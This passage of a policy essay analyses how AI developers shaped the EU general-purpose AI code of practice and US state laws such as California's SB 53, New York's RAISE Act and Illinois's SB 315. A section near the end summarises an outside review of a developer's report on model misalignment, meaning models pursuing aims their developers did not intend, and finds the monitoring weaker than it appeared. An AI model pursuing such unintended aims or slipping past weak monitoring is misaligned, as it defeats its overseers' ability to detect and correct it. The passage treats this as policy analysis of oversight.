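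The second draft addressed that fear by limiting outside testing to certain cases and letting developers disagree with the testers' recommendations, as long as they recorded the disagreement. Developers had also worried that sending the AI Office a safety report might imply that they needed its approval. The drafters therefore made the report due when the model went on sale, and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. The final text goes further by letting a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release if it supplies an interim one at once.

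These changes show most clearly how the absence of a permit affects what companies ask for. Unlike a drug maker, which wants the regulator to review its file quickly so that it can start selling, the AI developers wanted to make sure they could sell without waiting for anyone to finish a review.

Developers did not get everything they wanted on testing. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) restored outside testing as the normal rule, with a grace period until November 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the draft was considerably diluted overall but made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from independent assessment. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, then asked the drafters to make all outside testing voluntary.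 It made the fair legal point that the Act's preamble allows internal or external testing, but the final text kept the requirement.

It also kept two exceptions. One lets a company rely on its own tests if it searches for a qualified outside evaluator without finding one, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but the company runs the search and may turn away anyone who won't agree to protect its confidential information.

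The exception for a "similarly safe or safer" model is more important. The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, exempts a new model from outside testing for a given risk if it is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". Any model on sale before the code's publication may serve as that reference, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. New models can therefore be judged against what companies had already chosen to release.

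Minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk also don't count in the comparison. A model that qualifies this way can apparently become the reference for the next one, once the company has completed its own assessment and submitted the report. If twelve models in a row were each 1% more capable than the last, the twelfth would be almost 13% more capable than the original. But the code calls for companies to leave a wide safety margin, and an attentive regulator would notice the cumulative increase.

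Established developers gain the most from this exception. To use it, a company must know the reference model in detail, and the code assumes that a company knows its own models. A newcomer with no earlier model would need full information about somebody else's, including its parameters (the numbers that training produces), or would have to pay for the outside test. The exception resembles a rule that raises rivals' costs, but the drafters trace it to their own second draft and to requests for clarity from "stakeholders", so there is no evidence that the leading developers designed it for that purpose.

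### Which risks a company must look for

The final code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers
- loss of human control over a model.

Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the second draft's main list. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make it optional. The third draft did so. The group concludes that the two companies coordinated. They may instead have copied the wording from a trade association, which would still be joint lobbying.

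This comes close to Carpenter's standard for capture, since the record shows what the companies wanted, what they did to get it and a change in their favour. But the drafters had another reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most advanced models, and much weaker software can also discriminate, for example when it screens job applicants. The drafters said other parts of the Act and other EU laws would deal better with some of the risks they had removed. Whether the public lost anything depends on how well those laws work. Under the third draft, a developer had to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to advanced capabilities, and would judge that for itself.

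The companies' side had less success on manipulation. The lobbying paper on the third draft argued for removing it from the main list on the grounds that manipulation depends on how a product uses a model and that the Act already bans manipulative techniques. The drafters kept it but dropped a sentence under which the risk was presumed to exist unless a company could rule it out without reasonable doubt, which would have been very hard to do for any chatbot.

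### Less paperwork and less publicity

Industry's complaint about excessive detail was partly justified. One of the second draft's "key performance indicators" was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. A company could reach that target by setting every level so high that no model would exceed it. The draft also called for the company to check every six months that it was following its own framework. Another lobbying paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, said such reports would take engineers away from safety work.

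The third draft removed the indicators and the regular checks on whether companies followed their frameworks. Neither would have stopped a dangerous model, so the public lost little protection. Companies' objections to these requirements don't fit the prediction that they like procedural rules. Completing a procedure gets an applicant a permit, but a company that can already sell its product gains nothing from it.

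The drafters found broad agreement that the code should include incident reporting and that the deadlines needed to be clear. Under the final text, a company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The lobbying paper on the third draft proposed only leaving out "near misses", where an incident almost happened. The final text still requires companies to report patterns connected with a serious incident, which may include data on near misses.

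These reports go to officials, but the public sees less. In the third draft, the drafters acknowledged that publishing safety frameworks and reports was already common practice in the industry, but they required it only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which they said matched the Act better. The final text requires developers to publish only summaries, and not even those for models that qualify as similarly safe. Members of Parliament protested that the last round had removed public transparency measures.

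A company seeking buyers' trust should want the public to see its results. The developers had published such reports voluntarily, and some may have wanted to keep deciding what went into them. The result is that the regulator gets more information than the people at risk, as with airline crash reports in the 1920s.

### Whether the code would stop a dangerous model

Before release, a signatory must identify its model's risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. The signatory sets the criteria for acceptable risk in its own framework and must justify them.

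Suppose two companies test how often their models give a novice useful help towards a biological weapon, and both models do so in 30% of trials. One company set its limit at 20% and the other at 50%. The first must add safeguards, while the second may release its model as it is. Both comply with the code if the AI Office accepts their reasons for the limits.

The entry rule is therefore mostly procedural, though demanding. Outside evaluators should get enough time (20 business days is usually appropriate, according to the code) and, where suitable, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. These conditions would make it harder for a company to overlook a danger. But the evaluators' findings don't bind the company, and under the code no result automatically fails a model.

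The Commission has stronger powers after a model is released. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that from 2 August 2026 it can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. These powers could make the rule rigorous in practice if officials used them against a company whose limits were too loose, because they could point to a dangerous product and order its removal.

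Applying the safety chapter takes expertise. The chairs who drafted it praised the AI Office's staff when they published it, but wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had assumed that the chapter would apply to between five and 15 companies. Under the Act, a model is presumed to be risky if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would soon pass that threshold. A small office could therefore spend its time on models much less capable than the leading ones.

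### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's list of signatories to the EU's AI code of practice, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, Cohere and the French developer Mistral AI. Anthropic and Amazon also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025).

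Meta announced in February 2025, before the third draft existed, that it would not sign the code, so its refusal is poor evidence that the final version was too strict. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, did object to the final text, calling it overly prescriptive and broader than the Act, though it agreed that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures.

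The companies may have been more concerned about copyright than safety. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had pushed back on outside evaluation, "but it is nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". xAI's choice of chapter fits that account. A copyright rule could affect the data every model needs, while the safety chapter mostly formalised work the leading developers were already doing.

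Companies had leverage over the drafting because they could refuse to sign. Officials wanted well-known companies among the signatories, and another civil society participant said that without them the code would be "a joke". Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Oueslati argue that the Commission underestimated its bargaining position. The Act binds companies whether they sign or not, and the Commission can give the code general validity without their consent. The Commission therefore needed signatures less than it appeared to during the drafting, unless officials doubted that they could enforce the Act against companies that didn't sign.

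### Company frameworks written into state law

American states started from documents the companies had written themselves. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. Each framework describes dangerous abilities a model might develop, the tests for them and the safeguards that would follow.

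California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made publication a legal duty for large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue). Similar duties begin in New York on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time.

| Duty | Large developers' practice before the laws | What the laws add |
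|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Common | Penalties for a company that does not publish or follow it |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Voluntary and irregular | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Depended on the company | Legal protection in California |
| Tell the state about risks from models used only inside the company | Rare | Regular summaries in California |
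| Independent audit | Some outside tests, on terms agreed with the company | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |

The duty to follow a published framework constrains a company less than it seems to, because the company can rewrite the framework. California requires it to publish any material change, and the reason for it, within 30 days. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. A company with such a clause could lower its standards and still comply with its framework. The law would make the change public, which may discourage it but wouldn't prevent it.

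The fines are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual revenue.

### What the bills lost before they became law

Earlier bills would have done more. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and they largely did. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

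The same senator, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 in 2025, which did not ban the release of dangerous models. One version still required outside audits from 2030. Legislators removed that section in September, and Anthropic endorsed the bill within days. The technology industry had fought audit requirements before, so its opposition is a likely reason for the cut, although legislators also had to avoid another veto.

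New York followed a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Industry groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amendments. The amendments replaced much of the text with California's wording, removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. New York kept its deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

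Legislators in both states removed the clause that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. Its standard, "unreasonable risk", was vague, and a company could not have known in advance which test result would satisfy a court. Legislators could have answered that objection by defining the result instead of removing the clause. The remaining provisions mostly required companies to document and disclose.

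Developers also benefit when several states adopt similar rules, even if those rules are no more lenient, because complying with one text costs less than complying with three. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat a company as complying with state law if it had signed the EU's voluntary code or a safety agreement with the federal government. California accepted the idea only in part, by allowing officials to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

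Illinois then restored the audit requirement that California had dropped. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315, signed in July, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. Its effect will depend on what auditors have to decide, because an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could approve one that permits a dangerous release.

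### What METR's review found

In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which shows the difference between a complete safety report and a convincing one. Anthropic had reported that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend.

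METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right. But it agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, not because it trusted the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

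Such a report could satisfy a rule that requires a company to assess its risks and publish the result. It would also protect the public for now, if METR is right about the models' limits. With a more capable model, that reason for confidence would disappear, but the same methods might still produce the same reassuring answer, and a duty to disclose would not stop the release.

The review covers one section of one company's report, and Anthropic gave METR access to unpublished material. Companies that refuse such access may have better or worse evidence. METR's findings do show why an auditor needs more than published documents, since the unpublished examples changed METR's view of the monitoring.

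Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of this kind. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company. Only the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. They note that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. Illinois has until 2028 to decide how much of this influence to allow in its audits.

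### National rules, safe harbours and licences

Developers have also asked Congress for pre-emption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies which cooperate voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI rules. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that May, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, but Illinois still passed its audit law.

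Pre-emption can make rules stricter or looser, depending on what replaces the state laws. A national audit requirement would be stricter than California's law, but a ban on state rules with no replacement would remove even the duty to publish a framework. Anthropic drew that distinction in 2025, when it opposed the ten-year ban and supported a national transparency standard.

| Developer | EU code | Positions on American law |
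|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Proposed licences in 2023; opposed SB 1047 in 2024; wanted relief from state rules in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Signed | Cautiously favoured the amended SB 1047; endorsed SB 53; opposed the ten-year ban |
| Google | Signed | Opposed SB 1047; wanted federal law to override state rules |
| Microsoft | Signed | Proposed licences for the most capable models in 2023 |
| Meta | Refused | Opposed SB 1047; funded political campaigning against state AI rules |

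A safe harbour would give AI companies something closer to what a permit gives a drug maker. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their models, including known limits. That condition is procedural, because a product with a high error rate would qualify if the developer disclosed that rate. Ball's proposal for private certification would require more, because an outside body would have to approve the developer's practices.

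A few proposals would require permission before release. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. In 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. The theory of raising rivals' costs could explain the first position, because OpenAI was then well ahead and a licence would have burdened its competitors. By 2025 it had close competitors, including Chinese developers whom an American licence would not bind. Altman may also have changed his mind about how quickly a regulator could work, or adapted to a new administration that disliked regulation. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

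Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would bar companies from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. As a first step, the programme would give officials evidence about every advanced model, but a model that did badly could still go on sale because companies would only have to take part, not pass. The bill left it to the Department of Energy to recommend later what a permanent system should require.

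OpenAI reportedly received an informal "green light" for GPT-5.6 in 2026. Without written criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials checked the model for danger, and neither OpenAI nor its critics can say what result would have led to a refusal. A company that has to wait for officials has a strong reason to ask for such criteria, as the launch and drone companies did.
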